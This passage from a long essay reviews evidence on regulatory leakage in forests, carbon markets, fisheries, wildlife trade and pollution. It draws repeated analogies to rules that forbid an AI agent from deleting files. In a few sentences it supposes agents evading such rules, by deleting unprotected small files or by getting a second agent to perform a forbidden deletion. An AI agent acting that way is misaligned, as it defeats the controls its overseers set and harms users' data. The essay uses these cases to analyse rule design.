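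The moratorium has since collapsed. The largest soy buyers announced on 25 December 2025 that they would leave, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Top soy-producing states had passed laws that took tax benefits away from participating companies. In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld such laws but also ruled that the pact was constitutional, according to Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). At the end of November, Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

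According to a July 2026 study in *Science* that Sá Pessoa also cites, the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% over its first decade, and its end could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares of clearing over the next ten years. The moratorium's collapse also gives researchers a chance to check the leakage estimate. If the moratorium pushed clearing into other parts of Brazil, some of that pressure should now ease, though they will have to separate this effect from everything else that affects soy prices and enforcement.

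### When displaced logging leaves more carbon

Pan, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Carbon leakage in energy/forest sectors and climate policy implications using meta-analysis*, combined 230 estimates from 46 studies and arrived at a leakage rate of 39.6% for forestry. That is a useful starting point for a project nobody has studied, but the IPCC's 2007 table of forestry estimates shows how much variation such an average can hide:

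- For a hypothetical tree-planting project in Kolar, India, a survey of household demand for wood gave a rate of 0.02%.
- For the Noel Kempff forest project in Bolivia, a market model gave 5 to 42%, depending on its assumptions.
- For preventing deforestation in the United States outside the Northeast and the Pacific Northwest, market models gave anything from 0 to 92%.

The leakage rate can also change over time. In one American analysis, a national tree-planting programme lost 39% of its carbon benefit to leakage in the first 20 years but 24% over 50 to 100 years, as forests and their owners adjusted.

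*A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, the 2025 study that found harvest leakage to be a poor proxy for carbon leakage, helps to explain how a leakage rate can be negative. It compares two ways of holding back timber: extended rotations, in which the owner lets trees grow longer before cutting them, and set-asides, in which the owner never cuts them.

In *New research on forest carbon leakage supports ACR's approach*, Krapfl used the study's published data to calculate average leakage for American forests over 50 years, assuming that 5% of eligible forest takes part. Extended rotations leaked 29.6% and set-asides −0.8%, or about none, so the stricter measure leaked less. Krapfl has an interest in the result because he works for ACR, a registry that issues carbon credits and already deducts 30% for leakage.

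The Nature Conservancy attributes the difference to stronger market signals, which encourage other owners to conserve forest or manage it better. In an example from *Are Your Forest Carbon Projects Leaking?* (Thyr, Belair and colleagues, 2026), several projects in a region hold back timber, the price rises, and a landowner with poor farmland responds by planting trees on it. Other owners may log more at the same time, and harvest leakage is nearly always positive in the study, but the new trees can absorb more carbon than the extra logging releases. Thyr and colleagues also report that carbon leakage rarely exceeded 50% and that some of the negative rates were in the tropics.

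These results depend on a model in which owners anticipate future prices and invest accordingly, and they apply only to carbon. A new plantation can make up for the carbon lost from an old forest without providing habitat for the animals that lived there, so leakage could be negative for carbon and positive for wildlife.

### What happens next to a reserve

Researchers use market models to infer displacement from prices. Satellite images can show more directly whether clearing rises just outside a reserve, where activity-shifting leakage seems most likely.

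Balmford and colleagues cite a study of 423 East African protected areas in which forest loss around reserves often exceeded the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed deforestation inside their borders. The figures in the study itself, *Protected Areas* (Pfeifer, Burgess and colleagues, 2012), are less striking. *Protected Areas* compared maps of evergreen forest from 2001 and 2009. Between those years, unprotected forest across the region shrank by 9.3%, while 26 of the 48 national parks kept or increased their forest. The table shows how often the land around these 26 parks did worse than the regional average, with neighbouring parks merged.

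| Distance from the park | Areas with forest | Areas that lost more than the regional average |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 18 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 km | 17 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 km | 17 | 7 |

This is a minority at every distance, and the regional average is a poor benchmark for any one park. For example, Pfeifer and colleagues treated Nyungwe in Rwanda and Kibira in Burundi as a single park. Between one and five kilometres from its boundary, forest cover fell by 76%, about eight times the regional average. But unprotected forest shrank by 79.3% in Rwanda and 82.9% in Burundi, so the loss in this area was slightly below both national figures. Within one kilometre of the boundary, the loss was only 31.5%.

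Pfeifer and colleagues found protected areas whose surroundings lost more than their country's average, so some may well leak. However, they list founding dates from 1929 to 1993 for the successful parks with heavy losses nearby, and maps that begin in 2001 cannot show what changed when those parks opened.

Broader comparisons differ on how common the pattern is. *Deforestation leakage undermines conservation value of tropical and subtropical forest protected areas* (Ford, Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) covers 120 protected areas in the Americas, Africa and Asia between 2001 and 2017, and compares each reserve and the land around it with similar unprotected land elsewhere. For 55 of the reserves, deforestation was faster in the surrounding zone than in both the reserve and the comparison land. In 43 of those 55 cases, the extra loss outside exceeded the forest saved inside, which implies a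 leakage rate above 1. In 50 of the 55, the surrounding zone also scored higher than the reserve on irreplaceability, a measure of how much threatened species depend on a place.

Fuller, Ondei and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion from a much larger sample in *First, do no harm*. They compared deforestation rates in 3,398 protected areas and the land next to them with the rate in the wider landscape. Of the 2,575 protected areas that slowed deforestation inside their borders, 11.8% showed leakage. In 54.8%, the neighbouring land also had a lower deforestation rate than the wider landscape. Fuller and colleagues call this "blockage", and it would be negative leakage if the reserve caused it. The remaining 33.4% showed no clear difference.

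The two studies use different comparison land. Their samples also differ, because Fuller and colleagues calculated their percentages only for reserves that worked. How the studies classify small differences may matter too. Fuller and colleagues put a third of their cases in a "no difference" group. Without such a group, chance alone would put about half of all unaffected neighbouring zones above their comparison land. Ford's 55 cases out of 120 therefore do not show that almost half of all reserves leak, unless the gaps were large.

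The blockage figure needs similar care. A reserve and the land next to it may both keep their forest because they are too steep or remote to attract many farmers. *Effectiveness of Strict vs. Multiple Use Protected Areas* (Nelson and Chomitz, 2011) describes research in Costa Rica that paired protected plots with similar unprotected ones. Protected areas reduced deforestation there only modestly, and by much less than a simple comparison suggested. A reserve that prevents little clearing can't push much of it elsewhere.

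They also describe a study of Sumatra in the 1990s, which found that deforestation was 7.4 percentage points higher in the zones around protected areas than in equivalent forest inside them, and 24 points higher in the landscape beyond. Either blockage or remoteness would produce that gradient.

Fuller found blockage again around 91 state-run protected areas in the Brazilian Amazon. Mongabay's *Protected areas keep adjacent lands safe but face losing their own protection* (2021) gives her possible explanation, which the study did not test. So many reserves adjoined one another that building illegal roads nearby may not have seemed worthwhile, and much of the deforestation may have moved elsewhere. If so, the reserves protected adjacent land by pushing loggers further away, which would look like success in a study of the adjacent land alone.

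Fuller nevertheless considers leakage a smaller concern than governments shrinking reserves or removing their protection. The fate of the soy moratorium supports her view. Even at Villoria's rate of leakage, the moratorium saved almost half of the forest it appeared to save, but it can't save any if nobody follows it.

Paying landowners to keep their forest could also move clearing to land outside the scheme. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector* reviews such payments in low- and middle-income countries. Six studies in the review, from Mexico, Costa Rica, Cambodia and Ecuador, together suggest that the payments reduced deforestation. But only one study, an experiment in Uganda, tested for spillovers onto forest outside a scheme. It found no evidence of extra clearing in nearby forest reserves, though the test would not have detected clearing further away.

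### What separates high leakage from low

The estimates with an actual rate can be set side by side, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Case | What the rate counts | Leakage rate | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored British farmland (Balmford and colleagues) | Expected extinctions | About 500% | Any fall in consumption |
| US federal timber cuts (Wear and Murray) | Timber | 84% | Wildlife, and logging outside North America |
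| Soy moratorium (Villoria and colleagues) | Forest area | About 56% | Evasion by farmers |
| Forestry studies combined (Pan and colleagues) | Carbon | 39.6% | Differences between projects |
| Restored Brazilian soy land (Balmford and colleagues) | Expected extinctions | About 20% | Any fall in consumption |
| US forest set-asides (Krapfl) | Carbon | −0.8% | Wildlife |

Access to a wider market is one reason for high leakage. Softwood from Canada can replace softwood from Oregon, so customers hardly need to change what they buy. The IPCC expects less leakage where people use a forest only for subsistence, because no distant producer increases output when they stop using it. Those people may still gather firewood in the next valley, so some projects provide fuel from another source.

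Wider coverage also tends to reduce leakage, though less consistently. Leakage fell as the simulated soy rules grew wider, and the IPCC expects a low risk of leakage when a whole country or sector takes part. But Pan and colleagues found that larger coalitions did not always leak less. They also found more leakage where substitutes were closer, as the theory predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against the theory, because their data combine very different policies and methods.

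The damage a displaced activity does depends on the condition of the place it moves to. Soy farming destroys little forest when it moves onto existing American fields, but moving oilseed rape farming from Britain to Australia threatens more species than it spares.

Whether protecting a reserve leads to clearing next to it depends more on the pressure on the surrounding land than on the wording of the protection. Fuller and colleagues found that a reserve's size and official category were poor predictors of this clearing, while national population density and income were useful ones. Pan and colleagues similarly identified local economic conditions as a key driver of carbon leakage.

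Negative leakage, where it is real, also has identifiable causes. Higher timber prices lead other owners to plant trees, and a block of reserves makes road-building less worthwhile for everyone nearby. A rule that stops an AI agent from deleting certain files has no comparable effect, since it neither creates backups nor makes neighbouring folders harder to reach. Unless the rule also makes the agent more careful in general, the reassuring results from forests are a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

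## How much pollution has carbon policy moved elsewhere?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so climate researchers can add up emissions inside and outside a regulated area without comparing how fragile the places are, which conservationists have to do. They still disagree about how much pollution moves. Economic models forecast that for every 100 tonnes a carbon market prevents, about 27 appear elsewhere on average. Studies of what firms did have mostly failed to detect a shift in trade, but they do find that firms invest more outside the regulated area.

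A February 2026 review by Chen and colleagues brings together the two kinds of study. It covers emissions trading systems, in which a government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and requires them to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Firms can trade permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply can profit by selling permits to those that can't. In 2025, 38 of these systems covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

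### Five channels

Fear of losing business to foreign rivals has been one of the main arguments against ambitious climate policy, according to *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013). A steelmaker inside a carbon market pays for its emissions and a rival abroad does not, so the rival can undercut it and sell more, which is market leakage. The steelmaker may also build its next plant abroad, which is activity-shifting leakage. Chen and colleagues group both under a "competitiveness" channel and call the second "investment leakage".

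In the energy channel, lower world fuel prices lead buyers elsewhere to burn more. The technology channel usually lowers emissions elsewhere, which is called negative leakage, because a firm that develops a cleaner process to save on permits may also use or sell it outside the market. Carbon pricing also changes people's incomes, and so what they buy from other countries. This income channel raises emissions outside the market in some models and lowers them in others.

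Pollution can also move within the regulated economy, which Chen and colleagues call internal leakage. Some systems exempt small emitters, and models of these exemptions suggest that production shifts to exempt firms that pollute more. A rule that protected only files above a certain size would have the same weakness, because an agent could free as much space by deleting many small files.

*Climate Policy and the Energy Transition* (Sarkis, 2026) models a cap that binds firms but not households. Firms buy less fossil fuel, so its price falls for a time and households burn more than they would if the cap covered everyone. Yet if the government phases the cap in, people lose less than they would under the broader cap. Both policies reach the same long-run cut in emissions, so firms cut more to make up for households, which keep heating and travel they value. This advantage disappears if the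 government imposes the cap all at once. The model suggests that leakage matters less when the policy also fixes the total cut in emissions.

### What the models forecast

Chen and colleagues collected leakage rates from 25 modelling studies. The rates range from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The review presents this mean as an illustration, not as a figure to apply to any particular market.

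Branger and Quirion found a lower mean in an earlier set of 25 studies, published between 2004 and 2012. The studies' 310 estimates were typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14% for policies without a border charge. The newer mean includes some policies with measures against leakage, which should have lowered it.

The type of model may explain part of the difference. Most of the older studies used general equilibrium models, which simulate a whole economy and let every market adjust. About a third of the newer studies used other models, many of which covered only energy or a single polluting industry. Chen and colleagues found that general equilibrium models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, other things being equal. But earlier reviews, including Branger and Quirion's, found the opposite, so this explanation is uncertain.

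Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers compare their results with the existing literature and can change their models' settings, which may make the estimates more similar.

The forecast leakage rate fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions that a policy covered. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from European policy through the competitiveness channel falls from 28% to 3% if China joins. The drop is so large because China has a large market and energy-intensive industry. In another model, leakage through fuel prices depends more on whether fuel exporters take part.

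The carbon price, by contrast, made almost no difference to the leakage rate. A higher price can increase both the emissions a policy displaces and the emissions it prevents, leaving the ratio about the same. By analogy, widening a rule for AI agents might reduce leakage more than raising the penalty for breaking it, but the analogy is weak evidence. The archive example also showed that widening a blacklist can increase total harm if the target left unprotected is fragile enough.

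Governments can also target leakage directly, for example with a border charge like the EU's or an output-based subsidy. The subsidy pays firms for each unit they produce, so a steelmaker still gains by polluting less per tonne but has less reason to make the steel elsewhere. In the models, such measures lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. Taken separately, border charges lowered it by about 8 points and subsidies by about 6.5, but the subsidy estimate rested on few observations and was not statistically significant.

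Branger and Quirion estimated that border charges reduce leakage by 6 percentage points. In every pair of scenarios that differed only in whether there was a charge, leakage was lower with it. Leakage seldom disappeared, because a charge on imported steel doesn't stop buyers abroad from buying more coal when it gets cheaper. Border charges also shift part of the economic cost of climate policy onto countries outside it, which a count of emissions leaves out.

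### What firms did

Observational studies are harder to summarise. Chen and colleagues excluded 15 of 38 because of poor control groups, unclear reporting or other risks of bias. They sorted the usable estimates into four groups.

| Possible leak | What the studies measured | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade | Trade flows, by carbon content or value | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
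| Transfers within firms | Emissions of subsidiaries inside and outside the market | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade | Power generation outside the regulated area | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | Number and value of investments inside and outside the market | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the investment effect is statistically significant. The other three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Each average comes from only three or four studies.

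These numbers measure changes in trade, generation or investment, not leakage rates, which compare the emissions added elsewhere with the emissions avoided. Suppose a carbon market prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions and causes the emissions embodied in imports to rise by 3%. If those imports originally embodied 20 million tonnes, the increase is 0.6 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 6%. If they embodied 200 million, the increase is 6 million and the rate is 60%. A small percentage change in trade can therefore mean a high leakage rate, and an interval that reaches 0.09 doesn't rule one out.

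Investment is an even less direct measure of pollution. Some of the studies only count a company's subsidiaries, and a new subsidiary could be a steelworks or a sales office. Chen and colleagues call investment the main leakage channel, but the effect sizes in the table are in different units, so they can't support that ranking. The better argument for investment leakage is that studies keep finding it, among German and Italian firms as well as Chinese ones, and more strongly in industries that trade heavily or can relocate easily. Even so, one European study in the review judged the total leakage to be small. In China, the government's Belt and Road programme was making foreign investment cheaper at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much of the investment abroad was due to carbon policy.

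Forecasts and observations agree best on electricity. Under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in several northeastern American states, power companies imported more electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Across the American studies, the average effect was 0.39 for non-coal generation, with a very wide interval, and 0.05 for coal, which was just statistically significant. Cheap gas was also changing the power supply during those years, so the carbon market was only part of the cause.

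Emissions rose at the gas plants outside the market, which is leakage, but total emissions could still fall because the gas replaced dirtier coal. The long-run effect may be worse. One model in the review gives a leakage rate of 42%, but the modelers warn that the true figure could exceed 100% once it includes exports of the unburned coal and extra gas production worldwide. Another model gives 45% for California.

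Of these cases, electricity is probably the closest to a software agent's situation. Power from the next state is a perfect substitute for local power, and the wires are already there, so a buyer can switch without building anything, much as an agent can delete a different folder with the same command. Chen and colleagues consider leakage through electricity trade less likely in China, where regulated monopolies control transmission and distribution.

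### Sister firms in China and Japan

The average for transfers within firms combines opposite results. China tried emissions trading in regional pilots, and many of the regulated firms belonged to larger groups with sites elsewhere. In *Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) used tax records and ownership data to follow regulated firms and their unregulated sister firms. Production moved to the sister firms, whose emissions rose by 8.3%. With this increase included, the pilots' effect on total emissions was no longer statistically significant. Leakage could therefore have cancelled the whole benefit, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

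The leakage occurred mainly among low-emission firms, in areas with low regulatory risk, and where regulators set each firm's allowance as a fixed tonnage. A fixed tonnage would encourage leakage because a firm can save permits by moving output to a sister company. If the allowance rose and fell with the firm's output, moving output would shrink the allowance, so the firm would have less to gain.

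Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found significant leakage among listed Chinese firms. Companies with headquarters in a pilot city reduced their emissions by 44% by cutting output at regulated sites and selling sites off. A sold plant no longer counts towards the company's emissions, but it may go on polluting under a new owner. The remaining sites emitted as much per unit of output as before.

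*Evaluating regional carbon emissions trading in China*, which studied whole regions, contradicts both. It found no leakage from the pilots and attributed their success to energy efficiency and cleaner fuels. Regional totals may be too coarse to show a modest rise in emissions at particular firms, but the disagreement over how regulated firms cut their emissions is harder to explain.

Arimura's *Impact of Regional Emission Trading Systems on a Firm's Overall Carbon Footprint* describes a study of about 15,000 large facilities in Japan between 2009 and 2014, when Tokyo and Saitama introduced carbon markets. Firms cut emissions by an average of 5.7% at their regulated sites in Tokyo and 1.6% at those in Saitama. Emissions also fell by 2.5% at their unregulated sites in other prefectures. Arimura's explanation is that the markets made firms more energy-efficient in general, and that this outweighed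 any relocation of production.

The difference probably lies in how firms complied. A firm that cuts production at a regulated site can shift the unfilled orders to its other sites, and it has learned nothing that would help them. If it instead finds a way to use less energy, it can apply that method everywhere. In the storage example, an agent that gets a second agent to carry out the forbidden deletion resembles the Chinese groups. An agent that responds to the ban by learning to compress files instead of deleting them would do less harm to every team's data, protected or not.

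Neither pattern holds in every case. A study of multinational companies under the European Union's carbon market found no significant transfer of emissions to their sites outside the EU.

### Why the forecasts are higher

A forecast of 27% and an observed effect of 0.03 are on different scales, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. Still, most models predict some leakage through trade, while most trade studies find none.

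One reason is that the EU gave exposed industries a generous supply of free permits during the first three phases of its market, which most of the trade studies cover. Firms could also pass some costs on to customers, and energy made up only a small share of many firms' costs. The policy they studied therefore already had strong protection against leakage, and the studies can't show what would have happened without it. One newer study in the review, using data on the carbon embodied in imports, did find a small leak from the EU market.

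The studies also covered short periods. A company seldom abandons a working factory as soon as its costs rise, so a move may not be visible until the factory needs replacing. But short periods can't be the whole explanation, because studies of the Chinese pilots found a shift in investment within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

Firm-level studies also miss leakage through world fuel prices, because they usually compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. If a carbon market lowers the world price of coal, firms and households in dozens of countries may burn a little more of it, including the firms in the comparison group. That increase could be large in total, yet comparing two groups of firms would not reveal it. Economy-wide models can include it, but only by assumption.

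Model estimates may also be too low, because many models assume that capital cannot move between countries and so leave out investment leakage, the kind observers have found most clearly. Free permits are the most practically important explanation for the missing trade effect because the EU is now withdrawing them. Tests of AI agents could mislead in similar ways. A brief test of one agent that has easy, harmless ways to finish its task may find no leakage even if the rule would cause leakage in ordinary use.

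### Europe's border charge

The EU is phasing in a border charge to replace free permits. The Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does – and does not – make sense* explains that the charge is meant to make imports face carbon costs comparable to those of European producers. The definitive phase began on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity, according to S&P Global.

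The first year is a weak test because importers will not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027 (European Commission, 2026), and the charge doesn't reach its full level until 2034. But the price is already far above that of the Chinese pilots, at €82.32 per tonne for the third quarter (Crane, 2026, *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

The early evidence is more about trade than emissions. In January, analysts at S&P Global thought it was too soon to see an effect, because EU imports of steel and fertiliser had dropped in the first week of the year and apparently recovered in the second. By November, a consultant at EY was saying that the EU's charge and a similar British scheme were already reshaping the steel trade (Silva, 2026, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*).

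A change in trade doesn't show whether emissions fell. Triantafyllou, in *Developing-country exporters and rich-country environmental standards*, lists what an Indian steelmaker might do when a foreign market imposes an environmental standard: buy cleaner machinery, sell less there, or send its steel to countries without one. If it redirects the steel, European imports look cleaner while the steelworks pollutes as much as before.

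Scheduled electricity sales from six Western Balkan countries to the EU were 8.1% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This figure comes from a report by the Energy Community Secretariat, which oversees an energy treaty between the EU and its neighbours (described in Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). Sales from the EU to these countries fell by 40.7%, perhaps partly because Balkan hydropower plants produced unusually large amounts of electricity.

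The charge uses a default emission rate for the electricity's country of origin. Albania's rate is zero, and its hydropower exports continued. Montenegro's hydropower is just as clean, but it faced the same charge as fossil power, and little of it reached the EU. Scheduled sales from Albania to Greece rose sharply, but the physical flow on that route did not rise in proportion. Much of Albania's power still flowed north, towards Montenegro and Bosnia, so the contracts had changed more than the actual routes of the electricity. The Secretariat cautions that a single quarter with exceptional hydropower can't establish a lasting effect.

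The charge also has gaps that could allow leakage. Importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt, according to IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track?* (2026). European exporters lose their free permits but gain nothing from a charge on imports. Economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl therefore warn that exporting steelmakers may have less protection than before (reported in Haas, *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*, 2026).

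The charge also leaves out finished goods, so a company can avoid paying it on raw steel by turning the steel into components abroad and importing those. At the start of December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from January 2028 (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The Centre for European Reform had argued in November for extending the charge only where this would prevent leakage or close a loophole. It favoured including goods that European factories make from carbon-intensive materials, but expected little benefit from including goods that contain few such materials or that Europe already mostly imports.

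## What happens when a rule protects a kind of thing and not a place?

In forests and carbon markets, leakage mostly means that an activity moves somewhere else. A blacklist for an AI agent usually covers a kind of thing, such as customer records, so its closest precedents are rules meant to protect one species or restrict one pollutant. Under such a rule, the same trawler may catch halibut instead of crab, or the same factory may pollute the river instead of the air.

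This kind of leakage is harder to express as a rate, because there is no agreed way to compare harm to crabs with harm to halibut. Researchers therefore tend to report how much the second harm grew. Calculating a leakage rate requires further assumptions.

### Crab and halibut

Trawlers in the Bering Sea catch many animals they aren't fishing for, known as bycatch. Regulators created a "savings area" in 1995 to protect red king crab. In December 1996, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (1996), a federal rule closed parts of Bristol Bay to trawling because the crab stocks there had declined. These closures applied to areas of the sea but were meant to protect one species.

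The economists Joshua Abbott and Alan Haynie compared the winter fishery for rock sole and Pacific cod before and after the savings area began. *What are We Protecting?*, Haynie's summary of their 2012 study, reports that the closure caused "dramatic increases" in halibut bycatch but gives no percentage. Boats moved to other grounds. They also changed which fish they targeted, which changed what else they caught. Haynie expects the same in many other fisheries where boats catch several species together.

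Regulators now look for this effect in advance. In February 2024 the North Pacific Fishery Management Council decided against further fixed closures to protect red king crab in Alaska (KUCB, *Regional council says it won’t tighten fishing regulations in Bristol Bay*, 2024). The council said its analysis predicted that closures would increase bycatch of salmon, herring, halibut and other crab species, because some boats in the proposed area were catching plenty of their target fish and little else. The analysis also found that the closures would probably not affect the red king crab population.

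### Turtles and swordfish

Boats fishing for swordfish near the surface with long lines of hooks also catch sea turtles. After a court order, the US government closed Hawaii's swordfish fishery from April 2001 to March 2004. The closure didn't apply to foreign boats, which caught more turtles than Hawaii's boats did for the same amount of fishing. Any leakage here would be from Hawaii's fleet to foreign fleets, and the animals harmed would still be turtles.

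Chan and Pan, in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection* (2016), tested whether foreign fleets replaced the missing swordfish. They fitted a trend to the foreign catch in the North and Central Pacific from 1991 to 2000 and extended it to 2012. They compared departures from that trend with the size of the American catch. For each tonne the American catch fell, the foreign catch was 1.01 tonnes higher.

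A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Foreign fleets caught about 5,500 tonnes a year more during the closure than in the four years before it. The earlier trend accounts for about 2,500 tonnes of that increase, leaving 3,000, which is close to the 2,800 the American fleet lost. The statistical uncertainty range for Chan and Pan's estimate is about 0.3 to 1.8, and this doesn't include the risk of extending a ten-year trend for another twelve years.

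Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2009) had already estimated in *Unintended consequences* that the closure led to 2,882 additional turtle captures. Chan and Pan instead modelled Hawaii's fleet, which by then used safer gear, returning to its historical peak and displacing foreign fishing. In their model, captures across the region fell from 2,270 to 2,010 a year.

Scorse, Richards and King (2017), in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, argue that both studies mistake correlation for causation. Spain's fleet was growing on European subsidies, and mad cow disease had led European shoppers to buy fish instead of beef. In the western Pacific, only Taiwan and the Philippines increased their catch during the closure. Taiwan's increase came mostly from tuna boats, while Philippine fishers used hand lines, which catch few turtles. (The environmental law group Earthjustice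 funded an earlier version of the paper.)

Scorse and colleagues also point out that foreign catches kept growing after Hawaii's fishery reopened, when they should have fallen. That objection is weaker than it looks, because foreign fleets faced no new American competition. Hawaii's catch recovered only partly and other American catches in the Pacific fell, so the total American catch there averaged 2,010 tonnes a year after the reopening, compared with 2,047 during the closure. Even so, Chan and Pan's method would attribute the effects of a Spanish subsidy or a Taiwanese tuna boom to the closure if the timing matched. The closure probably displaced some catch to foreign fleets, but one-for-one replacement has not been established.

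Regulators could have foreseen the problem, because the United States already imported much of its swordfish. Yet foreign fleets in the western and central Pacific did not have to use turtle-saving methods until 2010, nine years after the closure began, and even then their rules were looser than Hawaii's.

Hawaii's swordfish fishery reopened under a rule about how to fish, which required boats to replace J-shaped hooks and squid bait with wider circular hooks and fish bait. *Reducing sea turtle interactions in the Hawaii-based longline swordfish fishery* reports that capture rates fell by 83% for leatherback turtles and 90% for loggerheads, while the swordfish catch rate rose by 16%. Boats also caught far fewer sharks, which is negative leakage if the new gear was the cause. A comparable rule for the storage agent would be to move files to a recoverable bin instead of deleting them, which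 would protect every team's files, whether or not the rule named them.

### Water bugs and their substitutes

In February 2020 Japan banned commercial trade in a giant water bug, the Tokyo salamander and a small fish called the golden venus chub, all threatened species. Kubo, Mieno and colleagues, in *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species* (2025), used 11 years of records from a large online auction site to see whether buyers turned to similar animals that were still legal to trade. For each banned species they picked three likely substitutes. They compared the substitutes' sales with those of a weighted mix of other animals from the same auction category, chosen to match the substitutes' sales trend before the ban.

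| Banned animal | Extra sales per substitute each quarter, first year (95% interval) | Extra sales per substitute each quarter, first two years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Giant water bug | 17.5 (14.0 to 21.1) | 22.0 (17.6 to 26.4) |
| Tokyo salamander | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.4) | 3.6 (−17.1 to 24.2) |
| Golden venus chub | 6.2 (0.1 to 12.3) | 6.2 (−2.2 to 14.6) |

Only the water bug result is clear over two years. Before the ban, the site averaged about 85 sales of the water bug each quarter. In the first year of the ban, its three substitutes together gained about 53 sales a quarter, which suggests a leakage rate of roughly 60%, counted in sales.

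The same arithmetic for salamanders gives a rate above 300%, because people had bought only eight or nine Tokyo salamanders a quarter and the substitutes gained 30 sales. Buyers switching species can't explain a gain that large unless demand had risen sharply by 2020. Something else probably raised salamander sales, or the comparison group was a poor match.

The choice of substitutes may be part of the problem. For water bugs, Kubo and colleagues looked for animals that sellers listed under the same name or that people searched for alongside the banned one. They found no candidates this way for the other two, so they used close biological relatives. In *Banning wildlife trade can boost demand for unregulated threatened species*, The Unjournal's set of reviews of an earlier draft, Jia Huan Liew found the choice well justified for water bugs but not for the others. Someone shopping for a pet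 may care more about its size and appearance than its ancestry. Liew also asked how the researchers knew that buyers hadn't switched to animals in the comparison group, which would hide some of the effect.

One substitute for the water bug was *Cybister chinensis*, a diving beetle that Japan lists as vulnerable and that has disappeared from five prefectures. The government banned commercial trade in it from January 2023, almost three years after the first ban. Buyers also turned to foreign giant water bugs, including a species from Brazil, so Japanese demand may have put more pressure on wild populations abroad. Kubo and colleagues warn of a loop in which each new ban sends buyers to the next legal species.

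The government could have found these candidates before the ban, since the trade names and search records already existed. Another warning sign was that many people evidently still wanted the banned water bug. Its average price reached about $117 in the quarter when the government announced the ban, compared with a long-run average of $33.

International rules may make such foresight harder. *Think Before You Act* argues that CITES, the main treaty on trade in endangered species, neither requires nor allows countries to consider the effects of listing a species when they decide whether to do so. Some people involved in the treaty are now raising the issue. Earthmind's *Can biological evidence alone tell us how wildlife trade policies will work?* describes an event, held at a CITES committee meeting, on whether demand could shift to substitutes after a listing.

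Some evidence also favours the treaty. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, cites a 2023 study by Heid and Márquez-Ramos in which populations of listed species grew by 66% over 20 years in countries that enforced the rules strictly. Those countries may have protected the species in other ways too. The result also covers only listed species, so it can't show whether protecting them shifted harm onto unlisted ones.

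### From air to water

Under the US Clean Air Act, if a single monitor in a county records too much of a pollutant, the state must reduce that pollutant. A factory can comply by installing a wet scrubber, which sprays water into the exhaust to trap particles. The factory then has to dispose of the dirty water, which one power plant emptied into the Allegheny River.

Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used the government's inventory of toxic releases to measure how common such substitution is. Regulated plants increased their releases into water by 105%. In a longer draft of the paper, Gibson (2016) reported that the same plants cut particle emissions into the air by 38%.

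These plants initially released about six times as much into the air as into water, so the rise in water releases was smaller by weight than the cut in air pollution, despite being larger in percentage terms. For every 600 pounds of air pollution, a 38% cut removes 228 pounds. Slightly more than doubling the corresponding 100 pounds released into water adds about 105 pounds. The leakage rate by weight is therefore about 46% for a plant with that mix, although a pound of metal in a river may do more or less harm than a pound in the air. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the rise in water releases runs from about 6% to nearly 300%.

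Greenstone studied the same law in 2003 and found little sign of substitution. In the iron and steel industry between 1987 and 1997, releases into the air fell, and releases into water and land fell by about as much.

The two studies define a regulated plant differently. Greenstone compared plants in counties that violated the air standard with plants in counties that met it. Gibson found that, in the violating counties, only plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that recorded a violation reduced their emissions. A county average combines these few plants with many that made no reductions. When Gibson used county status to define regulation, the shift into water disappeared from his data too. He also excluded the years before 1992, because changes in reporting rules had made recorded pollution jump sixfold between 1990 and 1991.

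Another of Gibson's checks supports his result. Plants near an offending monitor had no reason to change if they released nothing into the air, and their water releases stayed almost the same. But his figures for metal producers, the group that includes iron and steel, don't fit the scrubber explanation well. Their water releases more than tripled while their air emissions fell by only 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their releases onto land fell by 78%, so some of the extra water pollution may have been diverted from land. Gibson's method is better suited to finding substitution, but the disagreement remains for this industry.

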